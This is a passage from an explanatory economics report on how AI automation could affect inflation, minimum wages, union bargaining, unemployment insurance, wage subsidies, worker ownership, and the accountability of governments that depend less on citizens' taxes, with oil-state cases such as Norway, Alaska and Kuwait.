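Interest rates and inflation would also keep some of their effect on spending through debts fixed in dollars. A household with a 200,000-dollar variable-rate loan pays 2,000 dollars less interest a year when the rate falls by one percentage point, whether its income comes from a job, shares or a basic income. If prices unexpectedly rise by 5 percent, the real value of the loan falls by about 9,500 dollars (calculated for this reference). Lenders lose what borrowers gain, so total spending rises only if borrowers spend more of the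 money than lenders would have.

The household benefits from the higher prices only if its income keeps up with them. A basic income fixed in dollars would buy less after a surprise rise in prices, much like a sticky wage. But a sticky wage also makes workers cheaper to hire, whereas a fixed basic income would not lower anyone's production costs.

### Why automation can raise inflation at first

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, automation raises productivity but also raises prices at first if the central bank keeps everyone employed. The inflation-adjusted wage that firms can afford to pay at full employment is (1 − J) times output per worker. If J rises from 0.40 to 0.43, output per worker has to grow by about 5.3 percent to keep that wage from falling (calculated for this reference).

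In the full-employment simulation described earlier, total pay falls by about 2 percent in the first year because output barely grows. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so the fall has to come from prices rising by about 2 percent. If the central bank allows no inflation, employment falls by about 4 percent that year (also calculated for this reference from the model's equations).

Once firms have installed enough machines, pay recovers and inflation falls slightly below target. The early inflation is highest when firms adopt what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies," which replace workers without raising productivity much. A phone menu that replaces a receptionist might be an example.

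The effect on inflation therefore depends on whether AI augments workers or automates their tasks. In the Bank of Canada model described earlier, Brault and colleagues find that AI that augments workers lowers prices in the industries that adopt it. If those industries are a large enough part of the economy, the central bank can restore full employment with no overall inflation, or even with falling prices. When AI automates tasks, restoring full employment raises prices in the affected industries and in the rest of the economy.

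Under widespread augmentation, falling prices for legal advice or software could offset rising prices for restaurants and building work, keeping overall inflation low. A central bank that looked only at overall inflation might then think the economy was in balance while low interest rates were overheating part of it.

### Warsh's argument and the inflation of 2026

Warsh argues that AI can hold down inflation by raising productivity. If pay rises by 3 percent a year and output per hour by 1 percent, the labor cost of each product rises by about 2 percent. If output per hour rises by 2.5 percent instead, that cost rises by only about 0.5 percent (calculated for this reference).

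The calculation assumes that wage growth doesn't rise with productivity growth. Fornaro and Wolf object that replacing workers also lowers the wage consistent with full employment. The investment boom in data centers is a more immediate problem.

Warsh has acknowledged this problem. In October he said AI was affecting demand before supply, though he still expected it to raise productivity eventually (ABC News, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy*, 2026). Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calls Warsh's view a long-run bet at a time when AI is clearly adding to inflation. Warsh didn't mention inflation in his November speech on AI, although many of his colleagues blamed data centers for faster price increases (Associated Press, *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, 2026).

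US consumer prices rose by 3.7 percent in the year to September 2026. That month, the Fed raised its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, its first increase since 2023. It left the rate unchanged in October, when prices rose by another 0.4 percent and core prices by 0.3 percent.

October has no official annual inflation rate because a government shutdown prevented the collection of price data a year earlier. Rugaber (2026), in *Inflation runs hotter than expected*, cites economist Riccardo Trezzi's rough estimates of 4 percent for all prices and 2.8 percent for core prices.

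AI is probably a small part of this. The war with Iran, which began in February, disrupted oil supplies and raised gasoline prices, and tariffs and strong consumer spending also pushed prices up. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, Abo-Zaid (2026) built an index of AI activity from patents, investment and data centers. He estimates that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US inflation between 2007 and 2025, and that the effect has grown in recent years. Even twice that would be only a fifth of the gap between Trezzi's 4 percent and the Fed's 2 percent target (calculated for this reference).

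The 2026 figures also don't look much like the inflation in Fornaro and Wolf's model, where firms need fewer workers and pay falls behind prices. Hourly pay was still rising slightly faster than prices in the third quarter. The economy added 165,000 jobs in October, well above the 65,000 that forecasters expected (Cameron, 2026, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*). Any contribution AI made to inflation is therefore more likely to have come from the investment boom than from replacing workers.

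If companies are competing for builders and chips, the Fed can raise interest rates to slow that competition while the job market is still strong. But if automation has reduced the wage that firms can afford to pay, higher rates would lower inflation mainly by putting more people out of work.

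## Whether wage floors, bargaining and job subsidies still protect workers

A central bank can influence how many jobs an economy has, but it can't decide what a warehouse pays or whom it lays off. Governments and unions can influence those decisions through tools such as minimum wages, collective bargaining, unemployment insurance and employment subsidies. These tools all depend on employers still wanting workers, but they stop working at different points as that demand falls.

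### Why a minimum wage can raise pay without costing jobs

In a perfectly competitive labor market, a minimum wage above the going rate reduces employment. But many employers have some power to set wages, called monopsony power, because workers can't easily move to a better-paying job. Such an employer may leave positions empty, since attracting one more person would mean raising everyone's pay.

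Suppose a warehouse has 14 workstations, and a person at any of them produces 20 dollars' worth of output an hour. Ten people will work there for 15 dollars an hour, and each additional 50 cents attracts one more. Hiring an eleventh person costs 15.50 dollars for the newcomer plus a 50-cent raise for each of the other ten, or 20.50 dollars an hour. That is more than the newcomer would produce, so the warehouse stops at ten. If the government sets a minimum wage of 17 dollars, the warehouse has to pay everyone 17 dollars, so an extra worker costs only 17. It hires 14 people, and its hourly profit falls from 50 to 42 dollars (calculated for this reference).

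The evidence is broadly consistent with this account. *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century* (Dube and Lindner, 2024) reviews 72 published studies that compare changes in employment with changes in pay. In the median study, job losses offset about 13 percent of low-wage workers' potential earnings gain. In the 21 studies of broad groups of low-wage workers, the median effect on jobs is practically zero. Equitable Growth's *New research finds $15 minimum wages raise pay and increase employment* reports that fewer employees quit after California and New York raised their minimum wages, which helps employers fill vacancies.

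Employers mostly recover the cost of a higher minimum wage by raising prices. After a large increase in Hungary, for example, customers paid about 75 percent of the added wage cost. Manufacturers that compete with imports have a harder time raising prices, and Dube and Lindner find more signs of job losses among them.

### How the price of a machine limits the wage floor

An employer with monopsony power has an additional reason to automate. Azar, Chugunova and colleagues (2023), in *Monopsony and Automation*, show that such a firm compares the machine with the full cost of hiring one more person, including the raise for existing staff. If a 1 percent higher wage attracts θ percent more workers, that cost is

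w × (1 + 1/θ)

If the wage is $15 an hour and θ is 3, the firm would pay up to $20 an hour for a machine that does the same work (calculated for this reference).

A minimum wage changes this comparison, because an extra hire no longer raises anyone else's pay. In the table, the warehouse from the example can also rent as many machines as it wants, and each can do the work at any station. The warehouse uses machines at any stations without people whenever a machine costs less than 20 dollars an hour.

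| Hourly cost of a machine | People employed without a minimum wage | With a minimum of $15.50 | With a minimum of $17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine available | 10, at $15 | 11 | 14 |
| $18 | 8, at $14 | 11 | 14 |
| $16 | 6, at $13 | 11 | 0 |
| $12 | 2, at $11 | 0 | 0 |

When a machine costs 18 dollars, the 17-dollar minimum prevents automation that would otherwise have happened, but when the machine costs 16 dollars, the same minimum eliminates every job. The table was calculated for this reference, and applying the model to a minimum wage is an inference that Azar and colleagues don't make. A real firm wouldn't switch this abruptly, because its tasks differ and machines take time to install. But the machine's cost still limits how high the minimum can go without eliminating jobs, so a government that wants to protect them may have to lower the minimum as machines get cheaper.

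Economists disagree about whether monopsony power speeds up automation. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Power* (2025), firms with more power over wages automate less, possibly because underpaid workers are cheap to keep, but they still automate more than would be efficient. Azar and colleagues theorize that monopsony power does speed up automation, and their data fit that theory better. In US local labor markets exposed to industrial robots, employment and wages fell considerably more where a few employers dominated hiring.

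If employers have no power over wages, the effect of a minimum wage depends on how easily machines replace people. Dube and Lindner give the standard formula for the percentage change in employment when the wage rises by 1 percent:

−(1 − sL) × σ − sL × η

Here sL is labor's share of production costs, σ measures how easily firms substitute capital for labor, and η is the percentage by which customers buy less when the price rises by 1 percent. With σ at 0.5 and η at 1, the loss of jobs shrinks from 0.8 to 0.55 percent when the labor share falls from 60 to 10 percent. With σ at 3, it grows from 1.8 to 2.8 percent (calculated for this reference). A low labor share therefore doesn't by itself stop a minimum wage from protecting workers. If machines are poor substitutes for the remaining workers, a raise hardly affects prices because their pay is such a small part of costs.

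### What happened to robots when minimum wages rose

The best study of minimum wages and automation is *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and four coauthors. They followed roughly 240,000 US manufacturing firms from 1992 to 2021 and used customs records to see which began importing robots. State minimum wages often rise when the local economy is strong, and a strong economy could also lead firms to buy robots. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors therefore compared firms in neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border.

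A 10 percent higher minimum wage made a firm about 8 percent more likely to adopt robots, relative to the average adoption rate. If 100 in 10,000 firms would otherwise have adopted robots, about 108 would with the higher minimum wage (calculated for this reference with an invented starting rate). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, describes similar findings for Turkey, China and Germany. However, another study that Dube and Lindner cite found the effect in China only in some periods.

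The American study doesn't measure what happened to the workers afterward. One coauthor, Robert Seamans, says in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the findings don't imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful, and he recommends retraining and other help for workers. Dube and Lindner compare two studies of low-wage workers in routine jobs. Both found that higher minimum wages reduced employment in jobs that machines could do, but their results differed on whether the workers found other low-wage jobs. Dube and Lindner think the broader evidence suggests that most did.

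That is reassuring only while workers can move to other low-wage jobs. An industrial robot that welds car bodies doesn't compete for restaurant jobs, but AI systems might eventually compete for most of the jobs that displaced workers would look for. In that case, the small job losses from past minimum wages would be a poor guide to future losses.

A minimum wage also does little for people who earn well above it, including many of the programmers and office workers whose tasks AI can already do. It doesn't necessarily reverse a fall in labor's share of income either. In the task model in *Minimum wages in an automating economy* (Eckardt, 2022), a higher minimum brings low-skilled pay closer to other incomes but doesn't raise low-skilled workers' share of national income.

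### What a strike costs the employer

Collective bargaining affects how a firm's revenue is divided, and workers' bargaining power comes from what the employer loses if they stop working. Suppose a company pays 100 workers $400 a day each, and its output is worth $100,000 a day after the cost of materials. If they all strike, the company loses $100,000 in output and saves $40,000 in wages, so the strike costs it $60,000 a day.

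Now suppose machines could keep 60 percent of production going during a strike. The strike would cost the company $40,000 in output and save it $40,000 in wages, so the company could wait indefinitely, even though it would still need workers for the other 40 percent of production.

Partial automation can also have the opposite effect. If 20 workers remain and the company cannot operate without them, a strike costs it 92,000 dollars a day. That is 4,600 dollars per striker, compared with 600 before automation (all figures in this example were calculated for this reference). The 20 could probably negotiate excellent pay, but this would do little for the 80 who had left, and it would give the company a strong reason to automate the last 20 jobs.

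The threat of automation can weaken workers even if no machine arrives. Basso and Rachedi use this to explain why pay responds less to unemployment in American areas with more robots. In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) measured German employers' power by comparing wages with the revenue one more worker adds to a plant. In the average manufacturing plant, workers received 79 cents for each euro of revenue an additional worker added. More exposure to robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs in parts of East Germany with weaker unions.

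This suggests that strong unions can offset some of the threat, but union strength may differ between regions for other reasons too. The share of German employment covered by industry-wide agreements also fell, from 59 percent in 2000 to 48 percent in 2011. Automation could speed up this decline or slow it. Byambasuren cites an American study in which people who feared losing their jobs to machines were more interested in joining a union.

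The effect of robots on pay across Europe looks small. Oleš, Prettner and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Wedge between Wages and Productivity*, studied up to 14 industries per country from 1995 to 2020. Industries with more robots per worker had a wider gap between what workers produced and what they earned. Doubling the number of robots per worker widened the gap by about 0.5 percent, and a tenfold increase would widen it by about 2 percent (calculated for this reference from the published coefficients).

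To check whether robots caused the gap, Oleš and colleagues predicted European robot use from robot use in the same industries in the United States, South Korea and New Zealand. Most of these estimates were similar but less precise, and one for manufacturing had the opposite sign. Industrial robots therefore explain little of why European pay fell behind productivity. AI could have a larger effect because it can do work in many more industries, but we can't test that with these data.

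### What dockworkers and screenwriters won

A strike at American ports shows what a union can obtain while employers still need its members. In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. The strike ended after three days with an agreement to raise wages by about 62 percent over six years. The two sides postponed the question of automation and settled it in January 2025, shortly before a second strike could begin.

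The contract runs until September 2030. It keeps a ban on fully automated port equipment but lets employers introduce some semi-automated machines, sometimes on condition that they add union jobs. The dockworkers had unusual leverage because containers have to be physically unloaded at a port, and West Coast ports could take only part of the traffic.

Hollywood's screenwriters needed much longer. The Writers Guild of America began a 148-day strike in May 2023. Studios had months of finished films and old series to show, so the loss of new scripts hurt them slowly. The strike was also about pay from streaming and the number of writers on each show, and AI wasn't its main cause.

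Under the 2023 contract, writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but a studio can't require them to use it and must tell them if any material it gives them is AI-generated. AI can't count as a writer and its output can't count as source material, so a studio can't pay a writer less by presenting a chatbot's draft as an existing story to adapt. The contract also requires minimum numbers of writers on many series. It left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts.

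The dockworkers' union limited which machines a port could install, while the writers' union mainly protected its members' credit and pay when a studio used AI. The writers' approach is easier for employers to accept, but it protects fewer jobs if AI lets one writer do the work of three.

Neither contract binds a company that never signed it. A new studio could make films without union writers, and if audiences liked the films, the unionized studios would lose business. A port is harder to replace, so the dockworkers' terms may last longer. But all these contracts expire, and each renewal depends on how much production a strike could stop by then.

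### Unemployment insurance when nobody gets laid off

Unemployment insurance protects workers and acts as an automatic stabilizer. In the United States, employers finance it almost entirely through payroll taxes. People who lose a job through no fault of their own typically receive about half their previous pay, subject to a cap, for up to 26 weeks in most states. This design suits an ordinary recession, in which spending falls, firms lay people off, and most of them find work again when demand recovers.

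It suits automation less well because a firm can shrink without laying anyone off. Suppose a company with 100 employees pays 400 dollars a year per worker into the system. It replaces people with AI as they retire or resign and ends up with 60 employees. Nobody makes a claim, but the system loses 16,000 dollars a year in contributions (calculated for this reference).

States charge employers more for unemployment insurance if their former workers claim benefits often, which discourages layoffs a little. Firms face no similar charge for jobs they never fill. The young people they would have hired usually can't claim benefits, because eligibility depends on past earnings. If AI mainly reduces junior hiring, as some evidence on young workers suggests, unemployment insurance won't cover many of the people affected.

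Unemployment benefits can run out long before people whose occupation disappears find new work. Someone who earned 1,000 dollars a week and receives 500 dollars a week for 26 weeks gets 13,000 dollars. If she needs two years to find work, this replaces only 12.5 percent of her lost pay (also calculated for this reference). Longer benefits would help her, but they would be harder to finance from a shrinking payroll.

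Governments could keep the stabilizer by changing what triggers it and who pays for it. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments to households automatically when the national unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its recent low. General taxes could finance these payments, and people who had never had a job could receive them too. But the unemployment rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. A trigger based on total pay or the share of adults with jobs would better detect a slow loss of employment, though it would need to adjust for an aging population.

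A permanent basic income would stabilize spending in another way, by continuing through a recession so that households living on it wouldn't have to cut back. But unlike unemployment benefits, it wouldn't increase when other incomes fell unless lawmakers added such a rule.

### How an employment subsidy supports spending and holds down prices

An employment subsidy pays part of a firm's wage bill, and a cut in payroll taxes has the same effect. Fornaro and Wolf recommend it as a complement to interest rate policy because, in their model of automation, it raises workers' income and so their spending, while lowering the cost of labor, which holds down prices. A rate cut also supports spending, but it adds to inflation.

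If the government pays a fraction s of wages, a worker who earns w costs the firm only (1 − s) × w. Firms still spend a share 1 − J of their output on labor, where J is again the capital share. Workers receive that amount plus the subsidy, so their income as a share of output becomes

(1 − J) / (1 − s)

In the earlier example, automation reduces the labor share from 60 to 57 percent of output. A 5 percent wage subsidy would bring workers' income back to 60 percent and cost 3 percent of output.

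In the earlier full-employment simulation, prices rose by about 2 percent in the first year. A government subsidy of 2 percent of wages would let firms pay the old wage without raising prices, at a cost of about 1.2 percent of output (the figures for both subsidies were calculated for this reference).

Fornaro and Wolf warn that the subsidy's effect on investment depends on timing. At full employment, workers' extra spending leads the central bank to raise interest rates, which reduces investment in machines. In a slump, the subsidy raises investment because firms expect to sell more.

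The result also depends on who pays for the subsidy. Fornaro and Wolf assume a lump-sum tax on capital owners, a fixed amount that they can't reduce by investing less. No government has a tax quite like that. If workers paid for the subsidy through a sales tax, they would lose much of their gain in spending power. A cut in payroll taxes would also weaken public budgets just as automation was reducing the tax base.

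### Why the subsidy fades as the labor share falls

A 10 percent wage subsidy adds much less to workers' income when wages are a small share of the economy. We calculated the table for this reference using Fornaro and Wolf's formula.

| Labor share before the subsidy | Workers' income with a 10% subsidy, % of output | Increase, in points of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.7 | 6.7 |
| 30% | 33.3 | 3.3 |
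| 10% | 11.1 | 1.1 |

The cost to the government falls in the same proportion, so the subsidy is no worse value for money, but it becomes too small to support spending across the economy. At a labor share of 10 percent, the government would have to pay 40 percent of all wages to add the same 6.7 percent of output (also calculated for this reference).

A subsidy that large would also break the model's assumption that the subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate. Suppose a worker costs 20 dollars an hour and a machine can do her job for 12. Any subsidy above 40 percent would make her cheaper than the machine. The government would then pay a little over 8 dollars an hour for work that a machine could do for 12. This could still make sense if she wanted to work and had no other job to go to, since it would cost less than replacing her whole income. But as the machine got cheaper,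 the subsidy needed to keep her cheaper than the machine would get closer to her entire wage.

The subsidy also goes only to people with jobs. If machines can do every task and few firms hire, a payment to everyone would support spending more reliably. Employment subsidies are therefore most useful early on, when the labor share is still high and automation threatens to cause a slump or push up prices.

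### Protections that don't depend on a job

A government can regulate the use of machines directly, whether or not the firm employs anyone. New Jersey has required attendants to pump gasoline since 1949, although drivers elsewhere do it themselves. In 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy and reserved the work for licensed professionals, who may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling.

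New Jersey's rule shows that a deployment rule can preserve jobs for decades after a technology has made them unnecessary. Customers pay for those jobs. If an attendant costs 20 dollars an hour and fills 20 tanks in that time, each driver pays a dollar for the service (figures invented for this reference). Such a rule works best for services that people have to buy locally. An Illinois resident can still talk about her problems with a general chatbot run from another state, and a rule protecting accountants or programmers would be even harder to enforce. Voters can also change their minds, and Oregon dropped most of its ban on self-service gasoline in 2023.

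A tax on automation is milder than a ban because firms can still automate when the gain is large. In *Artificial Intelligence and Market Power*, such a tax can correct excessive automation, but it also distorts how firms adopt AI that helps the remaining workers. To avoid that distortion, a government would have to distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them, and a company could easily describe one as the other.

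Worker ownership could also protect workers. Employees who hold shares receive part of the profit when machines replace them, provided they can keep the shares after they leave. Under many American employee-ownership plans they can't, because the company buys back the shares of departing employees.

The size of the workers' ownership stake matters too. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year in profit and pays 100 workers $50,000 each. If it replaces 60 of them with machines that cost $1 million a year, its profit rises to $3 million. If the original workers own 30 percent of the firm in equal shares, each worker's annual dividend rises from $3,000 to $9,000. A worker who lost her job gains $6,000 in dividends and loses $50,000 in pay.

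Full ownership would raise her dividend by 20,000 dollars, less than the wages she lost. But the workers would then control the decision to automate. If they automated and the 60 who left found no other work, the 100 together would earn 1 million dollars less than before. If the 60 could together earn more than 1 million elsewhere, the group could automate and share the gain so that everyone was better off (calculated for this reference). If they couldn't, the worker-owners would have a reason to keep them on that outside shareholders would not have.

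Some evidence suggests that ownership changes such decisions. In *How Did Employee Ownership Firms Weather the Last Two Recessions?* (2017), Fidan Ana Kurtulus and Douglas Kruse found that American public companies with employee ownership kept employment more stable when business was bad. Those companies may have differed from others in ways the data don't show, and keeping people through a recession is easier than keeping them when a machine can permanently do the job for less. Workers who own their employer also risk losing both their savings and their pay if it fails. A public fund that holds shares in many companies would spread this risk, but its beneficiaries would have no say in whether their own workplace automated.

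## Whether governments that do not live on workers' taxes still answer to citizens

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to lose a reason to consider their citizens once the state depends less on their taxes, work and military service. New taxes on consumption or AI capital could then raise plenty of money without restoring that reason.

### Why rulers bargain

The underlying claim is that when a government needs something from its citizens and can't easily take it by force, it has to bargain, offering something in return such as a vote, a court or a school. A government that gets its money, work and soldiers elsewhere has less reason to offer anything. It might still do so out of conviction or habit, so the weaker pressure doesn't determine what every government will do.

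Suppose citizens provide 80 of every 100 dollars a government spends, and an unpopular decision would lead them to withhold a quarter of that. The government would lose 20 dollars, so it would gain from any concession that cost less. If citizens provided only 10 dollars, it would lose 2.50 dollars and would gain only from concessions that cost less than that. The threat must also be believable, which depends on whether people can hide their income, move away or refuse to serve.

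The historical version comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers built up their states mainly to fight wars. Wars required men and money, which people resisted handing over, so rulers granted rights and representation in exchange for cooperation. How much they conceded depended on how easily they could seize what they needed. Dutch merchants could move their money, so rulers had to negotiate with them. Russian rulers relied more on forcing peasants to pay and serve, and shared the proceeds with landlords.

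Military service has also helped people win the vote. In 1971, while the United States was drafting men too young to vote, it lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. It ended the draft two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. Rights can therefore outlast the need that helped create them, although the government still needed young people's work and taxes. Being needed isn't always enough to win the vote, either. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but Southern states kept most Black residents from voting until the 1960s.

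In *The Rentier State* (1987), a book about the Arab world, Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani argued that a rentier state can keep taxes low and buy support with jobs and subsidies, so its citizens have less cause to demand representation. By Beblawi's definition, which Ross cites in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), a rentier state is one where foreigners pay the rent, the money goes directly to the government, and only a few people help to produce it.

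Some specialists doubt that taxation has this effect everywhere. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who argued that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but no pressure for democracy. The Gulf states also complicate the claim that governments answer to the workers they need. Foreigners do most of the work in Kuwait and Qatar, yet they can't vote and may have to leave if they lose their jobs. A government can need workers as a group and still concede very little to them if it can easily replace each one.

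### Oil and democracy across countries

Ross tested the claim on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 10, with its oil exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He adjusted for income, religion, earlier democracy score and OECD membership. The estimates imply that a country with oil exports worth about 45 percent of GDP, like Kuwait or Nigeria in 1995, scored 1.5 points lower than it would have without the oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but food exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings the government little rent.

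Taxes explain only part of the pattern. A country that collected 50 percentage points more of its revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services scored about one point higher (calculated for this reference from the published coefficient). But adjusting for the share of revenue from these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent. The rest may be because oil money can also pay for patronage and security forces, or because oil countries differ from others in ways the data don't measure.

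Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, investigated that last possibility. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it sold any oil, so comparing it with Denmark reveals little about the effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that resource wealth made countries less democratic. Ross's result also relied on comparing different countries. When he compared each country with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

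Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil's effect on democracy changed around 1980. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalized the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and started receiving the money themselves. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. The post-1980 effect remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country only with itself over time.

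In 2017, Lall reached the same conclusion with a different treatment of missing data, a common problem because secretive governments publish few statistics. Ross's 2015 review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, also describes a combined analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found a clear negative effect of oil on democracy. On balance, the evidence supports an effect, but mainly in recent decades and only where the government itself receives the oil money.

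Oil's effect on democracy is also much clearer in countries that were already autocratic. Ross's review finds that oil helps autocrats stay in power, while studies of democracies disagree. Some find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a smaller group finds that it protects rich democracies with strong institutions and endangers poorer ones. The 2001 estimates also show a larger effect in poorer countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of 800 dollars, a new oil field producing 10 billion dollars a year lowers the democracy score by 0.93 points, compared with only 0.16 points at an average income of 8,000 dollars.

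The history of oil gives little reason to expect that AI revenue would end elections in the United States or Germany. The danger may be greater in existing autocracies, where rulers could use the revenue to avoid ever holding free elections.

Voters can also lose influence while elections continue. All seven local studies in Ross's review, from Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and the United States, suggest that windfalls help officials stay in office. In Brazil, a 10 percent increase in windfall-like federal transfers to a town raised the amount of corruption that auditors found by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the candidates for mayor were less educated.

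Another study in the review found that autocracies used non-tax revenue to spend more on social programs, while democracies used it to reduce taxes on elites. In a democracy, an AI windfall might therefore reach rich taxpayers before it reaches people who have lost their jobs. But the political scientist Thad Dunning argues that oil money helped democracy in very unequal countries, especially in Latin America, because rich people had less to fear from poor voters when oil, rather than their own property, could pay for social programs. AI revenue could reassure them in the same way if they don't own the AI companies.

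### What happens when a government starts asking for taxes

Comparisons between countries can't fully separate the effect of taxes from everything else that differs. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied the first citywide property tax campaign in Kananga, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government launched it in 2016 and randomized the rollout across the city's 356 neighborhoods. In some, collectors went door to door, registered owners and asked them to pay on the spot. In the others, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves, and almost nobody did.

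The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. Weigel measured political participation by attendance at town hall meetings and by anonymous evaluations of the government. Participation rose by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 16 to 21 percent (levels calculated for this reference). Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the tax collection and saw no sign that the effect was fading.

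Being registered as a taxpayer made people more likely to participate, but those who had paid were no more likely to do so than those who hadn't. Most comments at the meetings were demands for better services or more say in exchange for paying in the future. One resident complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" This looks like bargaining, because people who hadn't yet paid could still withhold payment.

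Weigel's experiment shows that taxation can lead people to demand more of a government, but not that the government gave them more. ICTD, a research center on taxation in developing countries, points out that the experiment covers only the first contact between citizens and the tax office, so the effect could fade as people get used to paying. Three quarters of those who attended the meetings were men, so people who bear a tax don't all get the same chance to bargain over it. The experiment also started collecting taxes from people, whereas automation would reduce the government's need for taxes they already pay. Someone who has paid taxes for 30 years might keep making demands long after the government stops needing her money.

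*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) compared taxes directly with windfalls in Blora, an Indonesian district that relies heavily on money from the central government and expected large oil revenues. Canvassers visited 1,863 people, who were randomly assigned to a tax group or a windfall group and received a small payment for taking part in a budgeting exercise. People in the tax group got 14,000 rupiah and had to hand over 4,000, about 40 US cents, as a simulated tax to the district. People in the windfall group got 10,000 rupiah and paid nothing, so both groups ended up with the same amount. The canvassers also told the tax group how much of the district's budget came from taxes, and the windfall group how much came from windfalls.

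The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and to act against the politician in office. Paler also told some people in both groups how the district spent its money, including that only about 30 percent went to direct programs and services for citizens. With this information, people in the windfall group cared as much about misused money as people in the tax group. Publishing detailed accounts could therefore create some of the vigilance that taxes create. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a 2022 check with Paler's data and code reproduced seven of eight claims. That supports the calculations, but it doesn't show that people elsewhere would react the same way.

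People may also monitor public money more closely if they think of it as their own. In a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, Alvarado (2024) found it easier to strengthen this sense of ownership for taxes than for the fees. People who didn't realize how much tax they paid were harder to convince that the money was theirs. A sales tax hidden in the price might therefore make people less watchful than a tax bill would.

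A government with a new source of income may keep taxing people. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighboring Indonesian districts before and after a 1999 reform gave some of them resource revenue. The districts that received the revenue spent more but didn't lower local taxes.

Taxing consumption, as Korinek and Lockwood propose for the first stage of automation, would keep everyone paying tax, but it would preserve little bargaining power for people who lived on a basic income. Suppose a woman receives 12,000 dollars a year from the government and spends all of it on goods that carry a 37.5 percent consumption tax. She pays about 3,300 dollars in tax (calculated for this reference). She might well feel like a taxpayer and care how the government spends the money. But she can't threaten to withhold the tax, because the government could stop paying her.

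### Norway, Alaska and Kuwait

Norway, Alaska and Kuwait all had large oil revenues but very different political institutions when the money arrived.

| | Norway | Alaska | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected legislature before large oil revenues | Since 1814 | Since 1913 | Only briefly, in 1938 |
| Personal income tax | Yes | Federal tax only, since the state abolished its own in 1980 | None |
| Main ways citizens benefit from oil | Public services and pensions | Yearly cash payment and public services | Public jobs, subsidies and free services |
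| Legislature today | Elected | Elected | Suspended by the emir in 2024 |

Norway had been a democracy for generations when it found its first large oil field in 1969. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and puts the government's net oil revenue into a fund that was worth around 2 trillion dollars in late 2025, or over 350,000 dollars per inhabitant (calculated for this reference). Under a rule parliament adopted in 2001, governments may spend, on average, only the fund's expected return, now set at 3 percent a year.

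This supports Drago and Laine's view that earlier institutions explain Norway's success, but Norway's government has always needed its citizens. They pay income tax and a 25 percent value-added tax, and the country relies on their work. According to Ross, fuel exports in 1995 were worth 13 percent of Norway's GDP and 46 percent of Kuwait's. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well while it still needs its people, but not what it would do if it no longer needed them.

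Alaska is a closer test because it stopped taxing its residents' incomes. Voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976, and in 1982 it paid every eligible resident $1,000. The payment became so popular that 83 percent of voters in a 1999 advisory referendum opposed spending the fund's earnings on government.

But in 2016, after oil prices collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and it fell to 1,022 dollars. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend had to compete with other spending in the yearly budget. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising full dividends, but through 2025 the state never returned to the old formula. The 2025 dividend was 1,000 dollars, which bought less than a third of what 1,000 dollars bought in 1982 (calculated for this reference).

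Alaskans' votes protected the fund better than the dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, while the dividend depended on an ordinary law that politicians could override. A country that wanted to guarantee its citizens a share of AI income might therefore put the payment in its constitution. Alaska isn't an independent test, though, because its residents pay federal taxes, federal courts protect their right to vote, and anyone who dislikes the state government can move to another state.

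Kuwait's rulers depended on local merchants for money before they had oil. In 1938 the leading merchant families set up an elected council, which the ruler dissolved within months. Oil exports began in 1946, and Ross cites the political scientist Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the government less accountable to the merchants. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for much of the time since 1963, and it has often challenged ministers. But the ruling family suspended it in 1976, 1986 and 2024.

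Kuwaiti citizens are well off, and most of those with jobs work for the government. Their experience contradicts the prediction that a state which doesn't need its people will leave them poor. It looks more like relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little control. However, Kuwait has only about 1.5 million citizens, and most residents are foreigners without a claim to the same benefits. Its treatment of so small a group is a poor guide to how a government would treat 300 million people.

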